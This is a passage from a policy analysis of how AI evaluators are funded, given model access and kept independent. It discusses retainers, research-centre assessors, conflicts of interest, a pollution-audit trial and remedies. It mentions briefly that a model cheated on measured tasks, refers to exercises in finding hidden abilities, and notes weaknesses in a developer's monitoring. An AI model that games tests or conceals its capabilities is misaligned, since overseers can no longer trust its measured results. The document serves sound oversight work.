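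| UK AISI's Alignment Project | Launched July 2025 | £15 million, up to £1 million each | Research on keeping AI systems under human control |
| EU code of practice | September 2024 to July 2025 | Not found | A code for AI developers, drafted by independent chairs, many of them academics |

These arrangements produced methods, studies and a rulebook, and their published purposes don't include emergency work. The EU code took ten months to write.

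Joint studies come closer to evaluation. UK AISI worked with researchers at Oxford, the London School of Economics and other universities to measure how well 19 AI models could change people's political views, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The study needed social scientists who could run large experiments, and few evaluators employ them. But it was a long research project, published in *Science* in December 2025.

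A university could prepare tests with CAISI under a collaborative research and development agreement, a common type of contract that CAISI has also signed with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). Under US law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but can't pay its partner, so the university would need a separate contract for a standby fee.

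When the European Commission appoints experts under Article 92, it can choose them from a scientific panel of up to 60 independent members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The panel shortens the search, but the experts would still need suitable equipment.

Britain has appointed academics part-time. Yarin Gal, who leads a machine-learning group at Oxford, was made a research director in 2023 at the taskforce that later became UK AISI. An academic who already works part-time at the institute needs no new contract or introduction when a crisis begins. A few such appointments would probably be more useful in the first week than a retainer with a whole department.

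### The proposal to make research centres the assessors

Mingyan Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists starts from the fact that Executive Order 14409 makes the NSA director both author and judge of the hacking standard. Liu wants the Defense Department to designate qualified federally funded research centres as outside assessors, and names four candidates. The funding figures below come from Gallo, and the other details come from GAO's 2022 profiles.

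| Centre | Primary sponsor | Federal research money, 2024 | How work reached it in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's National Security Engineering Center | Defense Department's research office | $1,432 million | 15-month orders for most work, yearly options for the Air Force |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Defense Department's research office | $1,361 million | Yearly task orders |
| Carnegie Mellon's SEI | Defense Department's research office | $147 million | Yearly task orders |
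| Center for Communications and Computing, run by the Institute for Defense Analyses | NSA's research directorate | $85 million | No separate projects |

Together the four spent about $3 billion, roughly 300 times CAISI's annual budget. Even a small share of their staff would add greatly to the government's capacity, if they had the right skills.

Liu argues mainly that the centres would be independent evaluators. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, and they have no stake in whether a model receives the government's label. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises a system that lacks this independence, in which companies test their own models or choose the vendor that does.

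Officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use after an outside assessor has examined them. Cloud companies usually pay those assessors, so Liu's version, which is modelled on FedRAMP, would be more independent. However, the restrictions apply to the centre and not always to its parent, so another part of MIT or Carnegie Mellon could still take research money from an AI developer.

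Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to models. Universities and evaluators could then find out before an emergency whether they qualify and what they would need to change.

The centres are much less independent of the government. The Center for Communications and Computing does all its defence work for offices within the NSA, so it would be checking its own sponsor's standard. The other three answer to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director's office and CISA, according to Defense One (2026), but neither has to approve the decision.

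A sponsor outside the Defense Department would make the check more convincing. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, sponsors an engineering centre, run by MITRE, that spent $250 million in 2024. It also sponsors a biodefence centre, which would be a better choice than Liu's four if a model became good at designing pathogens. Whoever the sponsor is, an assessor's disagreement with the NSA could stay classified. Hickok notes that the order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress, so the assessor should have the right to send any objection to the relevant congressional committees.

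Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the four centres already have defence contracts, secure premises and technical staff. This argument is more convincing for routine checks than for emergencies, because some of the centres rarely receive new orders. The Center for Communications and Computing may be the quickest to redirect, since it doesn't organise its work into separate projects, but it is also the closest to the NSA. An assessor with a standing order could avoid most of the delay by working alongside the NSA from the first day instead of waiting for its result.

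The main doubt is whether the centres know the newest models well enough. In GAO's 2022 profiles, none of the four lists AI among its core skills, though the centres have done relevant work since then. SEI wrote guidance with OpenAI in 2024 on testing language models for cybersecurity tasks, and MITRE published a set of tests for offensive hacking in 2025. Los Alamos, another federally funded centre, announced a project with OpenAI in 2024 to study how AI could help people with laboratory work. This work shows that the centres can design tests, but it is weaker evidence of their skill at elicitation, which takes constant practice on recent models.

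The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the government's AI work needs, and proposes a new federally funded centre under the Commerce Department. That centre's duties would go beyond assessing models to include standards and export controls, so the two proposals can coexist. But it would be slow to set up. In 2009 the Energy Department estimated that a competition to run one of its existing laboratories took about 18 months.

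Secure premises don't remove every security risk. Two hard drives went missing at Los Alamos in 2000, and in 2004 the laboratory shut down for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after a laser accident and the mishandling of classified data. If a government relied on one centre to assess models, it could lose its assessor for longer than most emergencies last, so it should give a second centre the same standing order.

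Before designating any centre, an agency could test its skill by giving SEI and METR the same hidden-ability exercise and five days to finish it. If METR did much better, SEI could still fill the large contractor's role in a joint team and leave the elicitation to METR.

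## Who pays the evaluators, and whether they stay independent

An exercise in which teams look for a hidden ability can show which team is better at finding it, but not whether that team would report an unwelcome finding about a company or government it depends on. Evaluators can depend on others in four ways, and most do so in more than one.

| Dependence | How it could bend a finding | Who is most exposed |
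|---|---|---|
| Developers' fees | The evaluator softens a conclusion to win the next contract | Apollo Research, Accenture and others that charge developers |
| Developers' permission to test | The evaluator avoids a question or a phrase that could cost it access | METR, Apollo, SecureBio, Transluce and anyone else who tests unreleased models |
| A few donors | The evaluator picks subjects, or an emphasis, that its donors favour | METR and other non-profits that live on donations |
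| The government as client | The evaluator gives officials the answer they want, or lets them keep it secret | CAISI, federally funded research centres, and small evaluators with one large retainer |

An evaluator can slant a finding without lying, for example by choosing an easier question, stopping testing a day early or putting the worst result on the last page. Officials reading a two-page report in an emergency would probably not notice.

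### Fees from developers

An evaluator that sells its services to a developer wants to be hired again. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price, as evaluators in older industries do, at least until better arrangements exist. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It also takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

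Developers make a similar promise. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that it had sometimes paid private consultants but that the payment didn't depend on their findings.

These rules remove the crudest incentive, but evaluators may still hope for more work. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may believe its next contract or continued access depends on a favourable report. They think letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and give the rubber-stamping of accounts before the 2008 financial crisis as an example.

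Other business dealings can create the same problem. Accenture, whose staff are evaluating Anthropic from inside, also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't mention that deal. Goodfire, one of the four organisations working inside OpenAI, reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, according to thezvi. Refusing that much money is a good sign of independence, but a firm that has attracted one offer may attract another. A government could use Goodfire's tools but ask someone else to judge an OpenAI model.

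Financial regulators often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that those limits would work for AI, since there are so few leading developers. If an evaluator earned $500,000 a year from each of six developers, each would provide about 17% of its income. To bring every developer under 15%, the evaluator would need about $333,000 a year from other sources, which the illustrative retainer of $375,000 would cover. To get below 10%, it would need more than $2 million from other sources. A retainer bought for speed can also make an evaluator a little less dependent on the companies it tests.

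Some organisations already mix their sources of money. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and built a leading mathematics benchmark with OpenAI, says in *Support us* that most of its money comes from grants and donations, but that it also has contracts with companies such as Google and with the British government. This spreads the risk, though readers need to know which client paid for which piece of work.

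### Permission to test

METR has tried to avoid the problem of fees. It is funded mainly by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it also takes no payment for its risk assessments, whoever made the model.

METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to gifts from employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now says it can't accept donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct.

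But METR still needs the companies' models, and the companies give it large amounts of free computing. The credits OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation were worth more than a year of the illustrative standby fee. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free computing and its work on unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

METR's choice of which models to assess depends heavily on access. Of the nine assessments it lists from March 2023 to early April 2025, seven were partnerships with the developer, and the other two were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone could download. An evaluator that lost a developer's cooperation would lose most of its chances to test that developer's models before public release.

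Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Those terms determine what an evaluator can find. At OpenAI, none of the embedded evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx in Boise State Public Radio. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

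OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, it also says that outside teams use their own methods to reach their conclusions. That freedom is valuable, but evaluators who cannot also choose their evidence can write an honest report that misses the problem.

METR's promises to developers could also limit what it tells a government. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff to base comments about companies on public information only. Outside official communications, for instance, they should avoid saying that no company has a model close to some level of ability. These rules make sense for an organisation that rival companies trust with their secrets. But a minister who asked a retained METR researcher whether other companies' models could also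 defeat Zero Energy might get no answer, even if the researcher knew. The government's testing agreements should allow evaluators to answer that question, at least for a few named officials.

The best evidence that dependence has affected an evaluator's work is METR's admission that worry about future invitations influenced how it drafted the Hugging Face report. No payment was involved, and the report was still very unflattering to OpenAI. An evaluator that discloses such an influence is probably more trustworthy than one that doesn't, but a government relying on METR should ask what it decided differently because of that worry.

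### Donors and the dispute over METR

Donors influence evaluators mainly by choosing which organisations and subjects to support, and rarely by telling them what to conclude. If most of an evaluator's donors worry about AI escaping human control, the evaluator will probably hire people who share that worry and spend more time on that risk than on others, such as fraud.

METR's named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme run by the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. METR also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. Its list of supporters includes pooled funds and many unnamed others, so outsiders can't trace all of its funding.

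In September 2026, just after Anthropic offered to host evaluators with employee-like access, critics attacked METR on several grounds. In a post viewed nearly five million times, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Bass argued that alarming stories about AI raise the shares' value and that the shares help pay for Anthropic's own safety checks. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim but did not check it.

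Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that Bass named as a link in the chain, says the shares did not literally go to his organisation. METR's list of supporters includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, but the list is incomplete.

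Other critics pointed to personal ties. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Critics also objected to METR's closeness to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and includes many people who fear an AI catastrophe. METR replied that it takes no money from leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

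The reply about timing addresses the board seat but not older ties. Christiano previously led alignment work at OpenAI and has also been head of AI safety at CAISI, according to Transformer. METR had meanwhile disclosed ties of its own. According to NPR, it shares an office building with some AI company employees, and staff on one evaluation had close personal relationships with people at the companies.

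AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging what models can do. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, similarly told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

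This is a good argument against banning everyone with a tie, but it doesn't justify any particular appointment. An organisation with 25 technical staff can often send someone else. Suppose 30% of METR's suitable people had a disqualifying tie to the developer under assessment. On the earlier availability estimates, METR could still send about five people in a quiet week (7.5 × 0.7), but fewer than two in a week when developers also wanted its help (2.5 × 0.7). Governments should therefore agree beforehand which ties rule a person out and which only need disclosing.

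The critics' argument about donors holds only if several steps are true, and even then nobody would be paying METR for a particular finding. METR has also published embarrassing findings about both companies, including weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. But a government has to persuade people who would rather not believe a report. If it ordered hospitals to shut down old systems because of a METR finding, the suppliers of those systems would bring up every one of these ties. Officials therefore need a second assessment from people with different ties.

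Choosing evaluators with no friends at the companies wouldn't guarantee their independence either. Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese companies could review each other's models. Reviewers from a rival company would know the technology well, but they would have an interest in finding fault.

### What changed when auditors stopped depending on their clients

Much of the debate about evaluators' independence relies on suspicion, because outsiders can seldom check a report against the truth. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a randomised trial in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan were able to do this for pollution.

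In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial of 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose their own. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant. Technical staff from engineering colleges then did back-checks, repeating the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

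Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter from chimneys, but back-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which favored the plants.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop that came mostly from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the old system's problem was not simply that it attracted dishonest people.

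### How much of this applies to AI

The yearly audit that Illinois requires of large AI developers is the closest match to Gujarat's old system, because the developers hire the auditor themselves. The trial is a strong reason to change this arrangement before a market of friendly auditors develops. The White House accord has a similar weakness, since each company finds its own outside auditor.

The trial is less relevant to METR, which takes no fees. METR would still need access to developers' models even if a central fund existed. Gujarat's regulator had legal power over the plants, so an auditor who upset one plant would still get into the next. An AI evaluator that upsets a developer may lose a client it cannot replace, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

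Anyone with the right equipment can also check a smokestack reading, but the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete depends on how the evaluator counts cheating, as METR's three different estimates showed. Back-checks would work best for plain facts about a test, such as whether the model got into the network, how many runs the evaluators did and whether they left any out. They would work less well for judgements about what a result means.

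Back-checks are easier for AI in one respect, because a second team can run the same model on the same test with the same settings, whereas a plant's emissions change from hour to hour. But the model must still be available, and the main model in the Hugging Face incident was not. The testing agreement should require developers to preserve a model until the back-check is done.

The researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so we don't know how much each contributed. AI evaluation may not be able to copy all three. Random assignment needs a pool of auditors, but a government might have only two or three teams able to answer a question about cyberattacks. Back-checks need only one more competent team and a copy of the model, so a government that can make just one of Gujarat's changes should probably start with them.

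Having few auditors could make them slightly more independent. Gujarat's auditors competed for plants' business, and a plant could easily replace an honest one. If OpenAI fell out with METR, it would struggle to find an equally respected substitute, and the public would notice. Evaluators as well known as METR could use that bargaining power to insist on better terms, but a newcomer couldn't.

### The government as client

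A retainer makes an evaluator less dependent on developers but more dependent on the government, whose officials may also want a particular finding. An administration that wants AI companies to grow quickly may hope to hear that a new model is safe, while one in a feud with a company may hope to hear that the company's model is unsafe.

A government can stop its own testing body from publishing findings, as the United States did with CAISI in June 2026. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries the original Wall Street Journal report, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials behind the halt, citing people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued testing and sharing its work within government.

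The report gives no example of officials changing a finding. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more influence over testing, and a White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together. There are also good reasons to keep some results secret, such as a newly found way to attack power stations. But the halt covered CAISI's model assessments in general and lasted for months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre still wasn't publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

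The Commerce Department announced CAISI's May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the announcement from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources say the White House ordered the removal.

A government that released its reassuring assessments and withheld the worrying ones could mislead the public as much as a false report would, even if everything it published were true. Officials might also cite an outside evaluator in support of a decision it had advised against.

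Freedom of information law may not help the public get an evaluator's report. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused to hand over important documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite reaching an agreement in September with the non-profit that sued for them. An evaluator should therefore rely on the fixed publication date in its retainer, not on the public's right to request a report.

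Officials can also ignore an assessment. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 days before the government took them off the market, but its results had little influence on that decision, according to Transformer. In April, the White House had removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer says people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The White House can't dismiss a METR employee, but an agency can decline to renew METR's contract, and losing a contract would hurt a small evaluator.

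UK AISI has had a better record. It published details of its July failure within a week of discovering it. It also has more influence over policy, partly because its people are close to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Supporters of closer ties between the American centre and the White House make the same case, hoping for more prominence and money. Such ties may well get an evaluator's findings read, but they also make it harder to publish findings that embarrass senior officials.

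Britain also has a conflict of interest to manage. UK AISI planned to have METR review the July incident, but METR lists UK AISI as a supporter, so it would be judging one of its donors. METR could probably risk offending one donor, but it should disclose how much UK AISI gives it, and a second reviewer without British funding would make the result more convincing.

A retainer creates more dependence in a small organisation than in a large one. A fee of $300,000 would be 30% of the income of an evaluator that takes in $1 million a year, twice the 15% limit that financial regulators sometimes use. Three friendly governments could each pay $100,000 for the same team and share its findings. Each would then provide 10% of the evaluator's income, and the evaluator would still have two other clients if one ended its contract over an unwelcome report.

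### Remedies

Evaluators depend on others for money and for models to test, so the practical aim is to spread that dependence among parties with different interests and to let others check the work.

The easiest rule to adopt is that evaluators' pay should not depend on their findings, and the industry has begun to accept it. The rule appears in AEF-1, the standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND and four others founded in December 2025. AEF-1 also calls for evaluators to choose their own methods and disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

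Brundage and colleagues support these rules, but say fixed payment is not enough while companies choose their evaluators. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose the evaluators in the programmes they announced this autumn.

Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay evaluators, including through insurers, a regulator-run fund, or an industry levy. They don't recommend any of them yet because the evidence is thin. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they would mainly care about the losses they cover.

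A levy could be small. At 0.01% of a combined yearly revenue of $100 billion, it would raise $10 million, which matches CAISI's budget and would pay for 26 of the illustrative retainers. The fund would need a board that neither the developers nor any one government controlled, because otherwise the evaluators would depend on a single paymaster instead of several.

**Assignment by a clearing house.** An independent clearing house, of the kind the Federation of American Scientists has called for, could draw an evaluator by lot from a list of qualified teams, so that developers could not pick a friendly one. Finding several teams free in the same week would be difficult. Suppose that three retained teams each have a 60% chance of being free, independently of one another. At least two would be free about 65% of the time. If every developer needed evaluators at once and each team's chance fell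 to 20%, at least two would be free only about 10% of the time.

It would be better to hold the draw in advance. The clearing house could assign each developer a team and a backup at the start of each year, and change the pairings regularly. Teams could use the year to learn a developer's systems, and an emergency assessment would not have to wait for a draw. The arrangement would also have to guarantee the assigned team access, because a developer could otherwise defeat the scheme by refusing that team.

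Assigning two teams to each question protects against carelessness as well as bias, but only if the teams don't share a weakness. Suppose each team has a one-in-five chance of missing or softening an important finding. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will fail 4% of the time. If half of each team's failures come from a shared cause, such as a developer withholding the same records from both, both will fail about 11% of the time.

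A government should therefore choose teams that depend on different organisations. METR and Apollo would make a weaker pair than METR and a federally funded research centre, because METR and Apollo both need the developers' goodwill, while the centre depends on its government sponsor. If a second full team costs too much, having someone else repeat a few randomly chosen results would be a cheap substitute. The first team shouldn't know which results will be repeated.

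An evaluator with a three-year contract has less reason to worry about next year's funding. But an agency can usually end a US contract early for its own convenience, as the health department did with Emergent, so a long contract gives limited protection. The retainer should set the dates of renewal decisions and have them made by someone who wasn't responsible for the emergency response. If the agency ends the contract within a year of an unwelcome report, it should have to explain why to the legislature.

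**Rules for refused access.** Evaluators will tend to soften their criticism if they don't know whether it will make a developer stop cooperating. Standard terms would help, because a company couldn't quietly offer worse ones to a critic. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. In an emergency, evaluators could report that they were unable to rule out a danger because the developer withheld certain records. Developers would then have a reason not to refuse, and evaluators would have a standard way to report a refusal without accusing anyone.

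Disclosure takes little effort, but it works only if somebody reads it and acts on it. SecureBio disclosed under the AEF-1 standard that it had received a day less testing time than OpenAI had agreed to, but the standard gives it no way to recover that day. Brundage and colleagues also note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so an agency checking an evaluator for conflicts would have to ask the evaluator directly.

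Cooling-off rules make people wait before they move between a developer and an evaluator, and the wait matters in both directions. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to please it, and developers can pay far more than a non-profit. But a two-year wait would keep many of the most knowledgeable people out of a field that already has too few. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task but not lead an audit.

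They apply a similar distinction to shares. Lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. This can be complicated, because an index fund may include AI companies and former employees of a private company often can't sell quickly. The list of shareholdings that the retainer requires should therefore be ready at signing, so the agency has time to sort out these cases.

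Somebody also has to enforce the rules. The AI Evaluator Forum consists of evaluators, and its chair works for Transluce, which is about to assess OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many co-authors who work for organisations that would gain from more auditing. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal. This new body would inspect audits, partly by having another auditor repeat them, and could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. To keep one government from controlling it, the paper suggests that several governments could appoint board members, with other seats for people from outside the AI and auditing industries.

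Setting up such a body would take legislation and probably years. Until then, an agency that retains evaluators could ask its own auditors or inspector general to repeat a sample of each evaluator's work every year and publish the results. These reviewers would need technical help from people without close ties to the evaluator, and universities would be a sensible source.
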